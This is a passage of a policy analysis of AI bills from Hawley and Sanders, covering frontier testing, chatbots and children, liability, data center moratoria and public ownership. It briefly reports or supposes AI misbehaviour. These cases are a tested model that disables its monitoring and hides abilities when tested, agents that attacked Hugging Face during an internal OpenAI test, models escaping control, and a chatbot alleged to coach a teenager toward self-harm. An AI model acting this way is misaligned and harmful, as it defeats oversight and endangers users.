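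- its interface engine, or whatever else puts the model into operation
- details of its training and architecture

Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these two duties. Violators would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation, and the bill sets no maximum.

The program would offer classified tests to measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Testers would have to try at least as hard to get around the system's safeguards as they expect real users to. The bill's definition of an incident combines fears about the future with present grievances. It includes loss of control, foreign enemies' use of AI as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people who run it. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets.

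Some of these definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario, for example, includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that ignored a request to answer in French would count. Unless the program separated such failures from attempts to avoid shutdown, its figures on loss of control would mean little.

The definition of superintelligence is narrower. A system must show all three of the following traits, or be easy to modify so that it does:

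- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended settings, toward broad goals
- it can match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks
- it could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control

Sanders and Casar's later bill gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system need meet only one. The larger difference is that S. 2938 would not make a system illegal, or give its developer extra duties, for meeting all three of its conditions. The bill uses the term only in the program's research duties. The department would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and, if that seemed likely, propose ways of "preventing or managing" it, "including potential nationalization".

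The bill would only require officials to study nationalization, but that is still a striking option for a Republican senator to include. Public ownership would not by itself prevent superintelligence, and the word "managing" does not rule out the government building it.

The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it every year. In the plan, the Secretary would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing, outline automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and say whether the country needs a new agency. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, it would have about nine months to test models and write the first plan. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

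### What would happen to a dangerous model

If the bill were law, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be a covered developer, and the Energy Department could ask it for the model's weights, training data and code. Suppose the company sent everything and cooperated with the tests, and the testers found that the model tried to switch off its monitoring software and hid some of its abilities when it detected a test. The bill would count both behaviors as scheming.

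The program must then give the company a formal report that identifies the risks. It must also develop recommendations for containing them, but the company doesn't have to follow these. Once the company has taken part in the program and disclosed what the department requested, it has met both conditions for deployment and may sell access to the model. A bad test result alone would not stop the release, but the department could describe the result in its next plan for Congress, and Congress could pass a new law.

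The department might have some informal power to delay a model's release. The bill does not define participation, so officials could argue that a company had not participated if it released a model before the tests ended. They could also keep asking for more material. A company in a hurry might make changes rather than fight in court, but one willing to litigate would have a good case because the bill sets no passing grade.

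Critics have read the bill as stronger than this. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, wrote that developers would have to submit their information to the Energy Department "for testing and approval", but the bill has no approval step. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a blog that follows federal security legislation, is more accurate. It notes that the bill gives the department no authority to regulate developers, but argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice and would certainly grow into formal regulation. Hawley might not object to that outcome, since the bill tells the department to draft the permanent system.

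The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wants much stricter limits but also published a largely favorable analysis of the bill. The analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), concedes that the bill would not by itself prevent superintelligence. It praises the bill for giving the government technical knowledge, creating an institution that a stronger law could use, and setting a precedent for imposing costs on AI development.

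The analysis also finds a serious gap in the bill, which defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore use a model internally for months, even to help build its successor, without breaking the deployment rule. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test inside OpenAI, so a rule about release would not have prevented the attack. MIRI's analysis recommends disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a system internally.

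The bill's wording gives the department a little more authority than that criticism suggests. It counts a company as a developer once the company takes steps to begin a training run, so officials could argue that they may request material during training. But no clause requires the company to tell them that the run has started.

S. 2938 is therefore weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous model. It is stronger in one respect, because it would let the government hold and examine the model itself, while SB 53 mainly gives California the companies' own descriptions of their risks. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, S. 2938 would not override any state law on frontier AI.

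### Chatbots, layoffs and lawsuits

The bill that has advanced furthest concerns children. In September 2025, Hawley invited parents to testify before a Senate subcommittee he chairs. Their children had died or harmed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Those invited included the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him in making a noose. Hawley told Compact, a magazine sympathetic to economic populism, that almost any working family in Missouri with children would say they were "scared to death" of what a chatbot might lead a child to do.

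He introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, with some of these parents beside him. According to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and make it a crime for companies to offer minors AI that solicits or produces sexual content. Hawley has since said the penalties would also cover products that coach children toward self-harm. Two Republicans and three Democrats led the launch, and his office later announced more cosponsors, including the Vermont Democrat Peter Welch. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 in April 2026. The full Senate has not voted on it, which Hawley blamed in June on pressure from technology companies.

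On jobs, the gap between Hawley's speeches and his legislation is much wider. He wants most jobs kept for humans, but the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, his bill with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would only make companies report the layoffs that AI causes. It would not limit how many people they could lay off. Hawley defends such reporting by arguing that the government must understand what is happening in the labor market before it can help workers adapt. Better figures could also settle some of the dispute over how many jobs AI has replaced, though employers would often have to judge for themselves whether AI was the reason for a layoff.

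Hawley has done more for unions on issues other than AI. In June 2026 he attacked AI companies, including Amazon, at the closed convention of the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reported that the House had passed his Faster Labor Contracts Act the week before. The bill would stop employers from dragging out union contract talks. A union with a contract could bargain over automation, so the bill might protect more jobs from AI than a reporting rule would.

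The fourth bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring product liability claims when a system harms them. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, led the bill, and Hawley joined him in September 2025. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker a parent can sue if it injures a child. In a statement from the Senate Judiciary Committee, Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety from the start.

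Reason magazine objected that this could conflict with free speech. The First Amendment now protects social media platforms from a duty of care over the speech their algorithms show to users, but the courts have not settled whether AI companies have the same protection. The Raine family's case against OpenAI could help decide that question.

| Bill | Target | Main duty | Sponsors | Furthest stage by December 2026 |
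|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Join federal testing and disclose requested material before release | Hawley, Blumenthal; Marsha Blackburn from March 2026 | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| GUARD Act | Companies that offer chatbots and AI companions | Keep companions from minors and disclose that chatbots are not human | Hawley, Blumenthal, Katie Britt, Warner, Chris Murphy; others later | Approved by the Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 |
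| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Employers | Report layoffs caused by AI | Hawley, Warner | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies | Answer in court for harm under product liability law | Durbin, Hawley | Introduced |

The GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to protect children, has advanced, while S. 2938, his bill on frontier AI, has not. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed the original committee referral as the bill's latest action in mid-2026. Senators of both parties find it easy to vote for protecting children, and the parents' testimony gave them particular cases to act on. The committees also matter, because the GUARD Act went to Judiciary, where Hawley is a member, and S. 2938 went to Commerce, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, prefers what Roll Call (2025) called a "light-touch" approach to AI.

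Marsha Blackburn, who had nearly traded away state control over AI models in 2025, cosponsored the bill in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her place on the Commerce Committee might win the bill a hearing there, but industry opposition could still stop it. The draft of her own wide-ranging AI bill, which her office published in 2026, has one title called the GUARD Act and another that sets up an advanced AI evaluation program with the same section headings as Hawley's. This is some evidence that joining the causes can help a frontier measure, since a senator known for defending children and musicians put the testing program into the same package. But the program was also easy to include, because it would not stop any company from releasing a model.

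### The OpenAI investigation

The attack on Hugging Face gave Hawley a reason to talk about loss of control. In early September 2026, as chair of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees disaster management, he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to open an investigation. Solender and Curi reported that the letter asked 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and requested a wide range of documents on the incident and the company's internal policies. Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its researchers knew that the agents had gone out of bounds, and he complained that the company had removed important details from its public report.

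The letter went further than his June op-ed and cited the Anthropic researchers' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley said he would look into both the attack and "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products." He also objected that the outside investigators had seen too little of what led up to the attack. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

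Hawley's central question to Altman was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" This turns a technical failure into the kind of complaint he already makes about social media companies, that they profit while others bear the damage. It also points toward liability as the remedy, which would leave a company free to develop what it likes and charge it for the harm afterward, whereas the researchers wanted the means to slow development down.

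At about the same time, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938. In a letter obtained by Solender, they wrote that swarms of rogue agents had removed any remaining doubt about the damage such systems could do to computer networks, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The leaders have not held the vote.

On September 30 Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. At the hearing Hawley promoted a bill, described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to a company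 or user that deploys an agent to commit crimes. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it by October 1, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

Two of the witnesses recommended more than Hawley had proposed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. Under Hawley's standard, a victim would have to prove recklessness, which usually means that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. That is hard to prove without the developer's internal records.

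Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, called for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, the stages where S. 2938 is weakest. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning of AI agents so people can follow what the agents are doing and why.

Lawsuits could still restrain frontier developers somewhat. A company that expected to pay damages if its model shut down a hospital or bank might test the model longer or hold it back. But the threat of lawsuits is weakest against the worst outcomes, because a disaster could cost more than any company owns, and nobody could sue after the extinction that Hawley's letter mentioned.

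### The dispute with the White House

Hawley at first hoped to win President Trump over. When he launched the GUARD Act in October 2025, he said he was optimistic that Trump would sign it and called him a champion of children's safety. His optimism was plausible, since Trump exempted child safety from the preemption bill he sought that December. Hawley and Trump had less common ground on frontier AI from the start. When Hawley and Blumenthal unveiled S. 2938, Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hold back innovation and help China.

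The disagreement became public in September 2026, when Trump was calling fears of extinction a hoax while Hawley was citing them in an official letter. On September 29 the White House announced that AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Hawley announced his liability bill the same day and held his hearing the next. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments from the companies.

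Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) summarizes a Politico report that Democrats praised Hawley's comments and that he had revived alliances on technology that broke down after he voted against certifying the 2020 election. Hawley's own party was harder to persuade. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred voluntary rules, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune said some light regulation would eventually be needed.

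Republicans at the hearing raised competition with China more than any other objection. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life and that the United States must stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but did not want to fall behind. Hawley has not answered this argument in much detail. In 2025 he listed victory over China among the promises of AI's promoters, and in his op-ed he wrote of leading the world in technology while preserving American values. He and Blumenthal gave a better reply in their letter, where they argued that agents that break into public websites are themselves a threat to national security.

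The objection is weak against S. 2938 in any case, because the bill would not make a cooperative company wait for its test results. It would be stronger against the licensing system that the bill requires the Energy Department to design. MIRI's analysis also raises concerns about foreign developers but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the permanent plan should explain how the United States could gain assurance about what happens abroad, probably through international agreements.

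A second objection is the burden on companies. S. 2938 would affect relatively few developers, but they would face open-ended requests for material and fines with no upper limit. The bill also provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to pay for the staff and computers for classified testing from its existing budget. A poorly funded program would burden companies less but also find fewer dangers. Hawley answers the objection about burden with his toy car comparison, arguing that other manufacturers already accept responsibility for what they sell and that he sees no reason to treat AI companies differently.

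Another objection is that S. 2938 would require companies to hand over their most valuable trade secrets, including the weights of frontier models. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying to train it. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and the bill provides for classified testing. But it sets no security standard for storing the weights, and it does not say when the department must return or destroy them. Hawley could meet this objection by letting officials test models on the companies' own computers. That would reduce the risk of theft, including by China, without weakening the tests very much.

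After heavy Republican losses in November 2026, Hawley urged his Senate colleagues to act before they gave up their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that his plans included a national moratorium on data centers. In February, he and Blumenthal had proposed a milder bill, the GRID Act, which would require data centers to supply their own power so that households did not pay for it. All of these bills expire with the current Congress in January, and Hawley will have to reintroduce them in the minority.

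## Bernie Sanders on jobs and a halt to data centers

Eight months before Hawley took up the idea, Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data centers, the computing facilities that train and run AI. His oldest concern, the treatment of workers, led him to the proposal, and he tied it to most of the objections he and his allies have to AI. His bill would probably slow frontier AI somewhat. But only one of its eight conditions for resuming construction concerns AI safety, and that condition would not restrict training.

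### How the staff reached 97 million jobs

On October 6, 2025, Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee estimated in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, or roughly three in five, within ten years. The losses would include 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

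The staff got these numbers by asking an AI model. They started from a federal catalog that divides occupations into tasks, and worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated 15,638 tasks from 774 occupations. It judged whether technology could automate each one within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully.
2. The staff combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.
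3. They converted each score into a percentage of workers who would lose their jobs.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The third step is the weakest, because an employer does not necessarily cut a job when a machine can do some of its tasks. The staff gave no formula for converting tasks into job losses, and did not account for the cost of automation, laws that might prevent it, or new customers whom lower prices might attract. If machines took over only a truck driver's inspections and paperwork, for example, companies would still need a driver in every cab, but nearly all the jobs might go if machines also did the driving. Neither outcome matches a loss of 47 percent of truck-driving jobs.

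The ratings are also doubtful. The staff did not describe checking GPT-4.1's answers against expert opinion or the history of automation. Many of the largest predicted losses are in physical work, such as moving freight and cleaning buildings, so the total depends heavily on GPT-4.1's estimates about the future of robots. The staff also left new jobs out of the calculation. They argued that machines might take those too, which is possible, but did not estimate how many.

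The 97 million figure is therefore poor evidence for any particular level of job loss, since the errors could make it too high or too low. The staff also collected companies' own statements, which are better evidence that employers intend to cut jobs. Amazon told employees that it expected AI to reduce its corporate workforce, and JPMorgan Chase expected about 10 percent fewer people in its operations division over five years, though these plans involve far fewer than 97 million jobs.

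The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future. Sanders left out these caveats when he told the Senate about his "well-researched report" in February 2026. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, described the report as a study done by asking ChatGPT.

### From jobs to human survival

The staff touched on superintelligence but treated it as a labor problem. In a table about layoffs and executive pay, they quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that superintelligence was "now in sight". They also wrote that software engineers were creating replacements that could then create their own. This describes recursive self-improvement, but the staff's concern was that it would leave programmers without work. Their remedies included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a rule letting workers elect at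 least 45 percent of a large company's directors, none of which would limit what AI companies build.

Sanders was already looking for an audience beyond the left. He published an op-ed with Fox News the day the report came out, according to his office's *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*.

He gave more attention to human survival the next month in a Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He had recently held a public discussion with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and now warns against it. Sanders wrote that Hinton told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. Sanders asked whether people would then lose control of the planet, a question he put last, after jobs, democracy, privacy, friendship, the environment and war.

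In February 2026 Sanders met technology executives in California. Gambino reported in *'Slow this thing down'* that he then told a Stanford audience that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the speed of the change. Representative Ro Khanna, the progressive Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, appeared with him and shared many of his worries but did not want a moratorium. Khanna preferred to steer data centers toward renewable energy and efficient water use.

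Five days later Sanders spoke about AI on the Senate floor. This time he raised the loss of human control near the beginning and again before the end, but spent most of the speech on jobs. He admitted that he had failed physics in college and relied on what researchers had told him, mainly that the people who build AI systems do not fully understand how the systems make decisions. According to the Congressional Record, he answered the argument about competition with China by saying that the United States should not race anyone to eliminate millions of jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

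Sanders ended by announcing a ban on new data centers. He said it would buy time to protect workers, make AI safe, spare the environment and hold down electricity costs. Data centers are a convenient target for a coalition with these concerns because they connect the distant danger of AI to buildings people can see and electricity bills they have to pay. But using one ban to address all these concerns raises the question of which ones Congress must settle before the ban ends.

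### What the data center bill covers

Sanders announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) presents it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Under the bill's text, U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a facility counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests:

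- its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define
- it can draw more than 20 megawatts of power and has either liquid cooling or the capacity to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers

The second test does not mention AI, so it could also cover a large supercomputer that scientists use for other research.

The moratorium would begin the day the bill became law. Nobody could start or continue building a covered data center or upgrading an existing one. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for breaking the ban.

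The department would also have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center. The bill lists eleven kinds of information for these reports, including water use, noise, wages and greenhouse gas emissions. The list does not include which models a company trains at a site or how much computing the training uses, so officials would learn very little about frontier AI from the reports.

A separate section of the bill would restrict exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or large-scale AI work. The Commerce Department would have to block these exports to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. Probably no country has all of these laws, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world, including American allies.

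Construction could resume once Congress enacted laws that ensured everything in the following table and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium.

| Subject | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity" |
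| Labor | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers; AI companies' wealth reaches the public; new data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards |
| Electricity and environment | New data centers do not raise consumers' bills; they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Community benefit | Affected communities can approve or reject a new data center; it receives no government subsidy |

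The safety condition resembles the way the government approves new drugs. A law that met that condition would be a frontier limit, because officials could keep a dangerous model off the market. But like Hawley's testing bill, it would let a company train the model and use it internally.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists "long-term economic and social stability" where Sanders's announcement had listed the future of humanity. The bill itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the original phrase, so she changed only how she presented it. She still spoke of "existential harm" to society, but her examples were surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electric bills. In March, the Associated Press had judged the legislation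 unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a story published by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

### Whether a building ban would slow frontier training

To train a much larger model, a company needs more computing, which it can get by using more chips, buying faster ones or running them for longer. Additional chips need buildings with enough power and cooling, so the moratorium would make them hard to add. It would also block replacing old chips with faster ones if officials treated that as an "upgrade", a word the bill doesn't define.

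A ban on new data centers could greatly constrain AI companies. Sanders told the Senate that four companies were spending about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, which suggests they need more computing power than they have. They use it to test ideas, carry out final training runs and serve customers. A company that lost its planned sites would have to cut back on some of this work, and the effect would grow each year the ban lasted.

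But existing sites would keep running. Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. A site with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ calculations a second, could do that many in just under four months. If the site were already open, the moratorium would not stop the training run. A company short of computing could also move chips from customers to researchers, so the public might lose services well before the company slowed its frontier work.

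Data centers abroad would weaken the ban further. The export section would stop American companies from shipping their new chips to data centers overseas, but it could not bring back chips already abroad or stop China from using chips it makes itself. The export section could also hinder international cooperation on safety. A friendly country with strict rules on dangerous models could lose access to American chips because it had no comparable rules on data center wages or subsidies.

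More efficient algorithms would weaken the ban even if nobody built another data center anywhere. If researchers halved the computing needed to reach a given level of ability every year, then after three years a data center could produce a model that would have required one eight times as large at the start. Sanders's later bill on public ownership accounts for this by directing officials to adjust its computing threshold every year as training methods improve. The data center bill has no such adjustment, and it is hard to see how a rule about buildings could include one.

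The moratorium would therefore slow the whole industry. It would be most effective against training runs far larger than any existing site could handle, but would do little to stop a company from training a dangerous model on chips it already has. The ban on construction would apply equally to a hospital's AI provider and a laboratory pursuing superintelligence, regardless of what their models can do, so it is not specifically a limit on frontier AI.

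### If Congress met only some of the conditions

If Congress met the labor, electricity and community conditions but created no system for approving AI products, the bill would keep the moratorium in place. But a later Congress could pass a law ending it, even if the safety condition remained unmet. The temptation to do so would be strong because homeowners would already have lower electricity bills and construction workers would have union contracts, leaving people worried about superintelligence to defend the ban almost alone.

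In the reverse case, Congress would require federal approval of AI products but fail to agree on labor policy. Construction would stay halted, possibly for good, since it is doubtful that any law can ensure AI displaces no workers. AI companies would have little reason to accept safety approval, because it would not let them build. If Sanders had made the end of the moratorium depend on safety alone, he could have used the companies' eagerness to build as leverage for a frontier rule. The other seven conditions brought him allies but made that bargain much harder to reach.

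Even if Congress met all eight conditions, companies could then build as many approved data centers as communities would accept, and no rule would limit the models they trained there.

### The unions divide

Sanders made his case at a press conference on April 16, 2026, with the leaders of several large unions, including Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, and Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers. Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous". Fain compared the industry's promises to those of the North American Free Trade Agreement, which many people blame for lost factory jobs.

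The leaders were less united than they appeared. According to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), only two of them, from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions, explicitly supported a slowdown. Of those two unions, only the nurses' had formally endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said afterward that she had stood with Sanders but that her union "did not call for the moratorium".

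Construction unions opposed a halt to data centers outright. In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centers, arguing that a ban would eliminate work for union members and hold back local economies. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), which represents more than three million workers, has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft to build facilities and train workers. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, Levy (2026) described the building trades as "intertwined" with the world's richest companies.

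Their objection is serious for a politician who began with jobs, because Sanders would stop work that electricians have now to prevent losses that other workers may suffer later. Todd Vachon, a labor scholar at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that union members without construction work are "basically on unemployment" until the benefits run out. The bill promises union jobs at future data centers but offers these workers nothing while the ban lasts. Data centers made up 2.3 percent of American construction spending, so the national loss would be limited, but it would fall heavily on the trades that specialize in them.

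The AAUP, a professors' union that endorsed the moratorium, rejected what it called a "false choice" between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology. The bill is ultimately meant to achieve both, but that does not resolve the objection that electricians would be out of work in the meantime.

The building trades want standards for data center construction rather than a halt to it. In January NABTU (2026) endorsed a Senate bill that would promote worker protections at data center projects. In June the AFL-CIO adopted a resolution calling for union labor on data centers, for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for safeguards on AI in the workplace. These positions come close to a settlement that meets labor and electricity demands but leaves out frontier safety. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell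 short.

The construction unions helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. Those bills were milder than a national moratorium.

### A public stake in AI companies

In June 2026 Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. He set out the idea in the New York Times and released a Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI services, data centers, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock. A company with 100 shares would create 100 more and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Later stock issues would also be taxed to keep the fund's share at half.

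*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year to start. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year. That is about $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people.

Finding the cash would be harder. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its stock and that Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not currently profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders about $700 billion a year in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

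The formula also gives the public a financial interest in AI's growth. The fund could pay about $2,000 a person if the companies' value doubled, and about $500 if it halved. Sanders presented this as an advantage in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, writing that the benefits to Americans would grow along with the companies. Three months earlier, he had proposed a moratorium that would probably make those companies less valuable.

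Hamilton Nolan, a labor journalist who shares Sanders's fears about AI, argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that this financial interest would do great harm by teaching citizens to think like investors. The fund would reduce the wealth of AI's owners, but people who depended on AI profits would have less reason to resist job losses or superintelligence, since both could make the companies richer. Nolan would rather regulate the companies strictly and tax them.

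Other critics worry more about the government's motives. The security expert Bruce Schneier does not oppose public ownership outright, but in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* he warns that it would give the government a reason to remove regulations. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who expects a conflict of interest that could make officials "think twice" about acting against a company the government partly owns, including on safety.

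At first the payment would probably be too small to change many minds. A worker who expected to lose a $50,000 job would hardly welcome faster AI for $1,000. People's interest in faster AI would become much stronger if Sanders's longer-term plan succeeded and the fund paid for health care, education and housing, because slowing AI could then mean cutting services that families relied on.

Sanders answers that control matters more than the money. In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, he called the public's half of the board seats "the more important point". Public directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill would protect them from lawsuits when they put these goals ahead of profit. In principle, they could vote against a dangerous project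 even if it would raise the payments.

This is a real answer to the charge that public directors would have to act like ordinary investors. It does not deal with Nolan's concern about what voters would come to want, and the bill limits the directors in three ways:

- With half the votes, they could block a proposal that needed the board's approval, but they could not impose a safety rule that the other half opposed.
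- A seven-member commission would choose them, and the president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the House and Senate majorities. A government that wanted faster AI could appoint people who agreed.
- The commission could not use its votes in a way that coordinated the conduct of competing companies. This is meant to prevent a cartel, but it might also stop the commission from slowing all the leading laboratories together, which is what a pause would require.

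Supporters of AI investment object that the plan would slow the industry too much. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that political goals would replace commercial judgment in the boardroom and deprive customers of new products. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* contends that a tax on gross receipts would take money that unprofitable companies need to reinvest. That misreads the bill, which uses receipts to decide which companies it covers and then takes shares in them. But new investors would know that the fund would immediately receive as many shares as they did, and many would offer less money or none. That drop in investment might appeal to someone who wants to slow frontier AI, although it would also reduce the payments.

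AI companies have shown interest in a public stake that carries no control. Fortune (2026) described discussions with the Trump administration about a plan in which the companies would voluntarily hand over shares and the government would pass the returns to the public. OpenAI's Sam Altman had first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, but Sanders told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about Sanders's own plan. If Congress ever bargained over a public stake, the payment would be much easier to keep than the power to block company decisions. If that power were dropped, Americans would have the financial interest in AI's growth that Nolan fears, without the safeguard that Sanders considers more important than the money.

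### A letter to three companies

On August 10, 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. He wrote about loss of control and the possibility that AI could help people make biological weapons, and did not mention jobs, electricity or children. He said that researchers had just used AI to create new viruses for the first time, and that Anthropic and Meta had also reported models escaping their control.

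Sanders (2026) based the request on the companies' own promises about when they would stop, and wrote, "That moment is here." Anthropic had committed in 2023 to pause when its ability to scale up its models outran its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta had said it would stop development if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce, and OpenAI had said it would halt at a critical level of capability until it had strong safeguards.

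Holding the executives to their own promises was an effective way to pressure them, but the argument was incomplete. Each promise depended on a model meeting a particular test, and Sanders did not show that any had. He also did not say how long the pause should last, what work it should cover or what would allow development to resume. He wanted the companies to stop at once, but the laboratory employees whose July statement he cited had asked for the means to slow down later.

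The letter had no legal force, but Sanders warned that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not. Twenty-four days later, his Senate office announced the bill to ban superintelligence.

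## Steve Bannon and the appeal to presidential action

Sanders pressed the companies and the Senate to act, while Bannon is appealing to President Trump. He wants Trump to order that any potentially dangerous frontier model get government approval before its public release, which would limit frontier AI more directly than any of Hawley's bills. But Trump has called fears of human extinction a hoax and has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with the companies.

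### Transhumanism, work and the "oligarchs"

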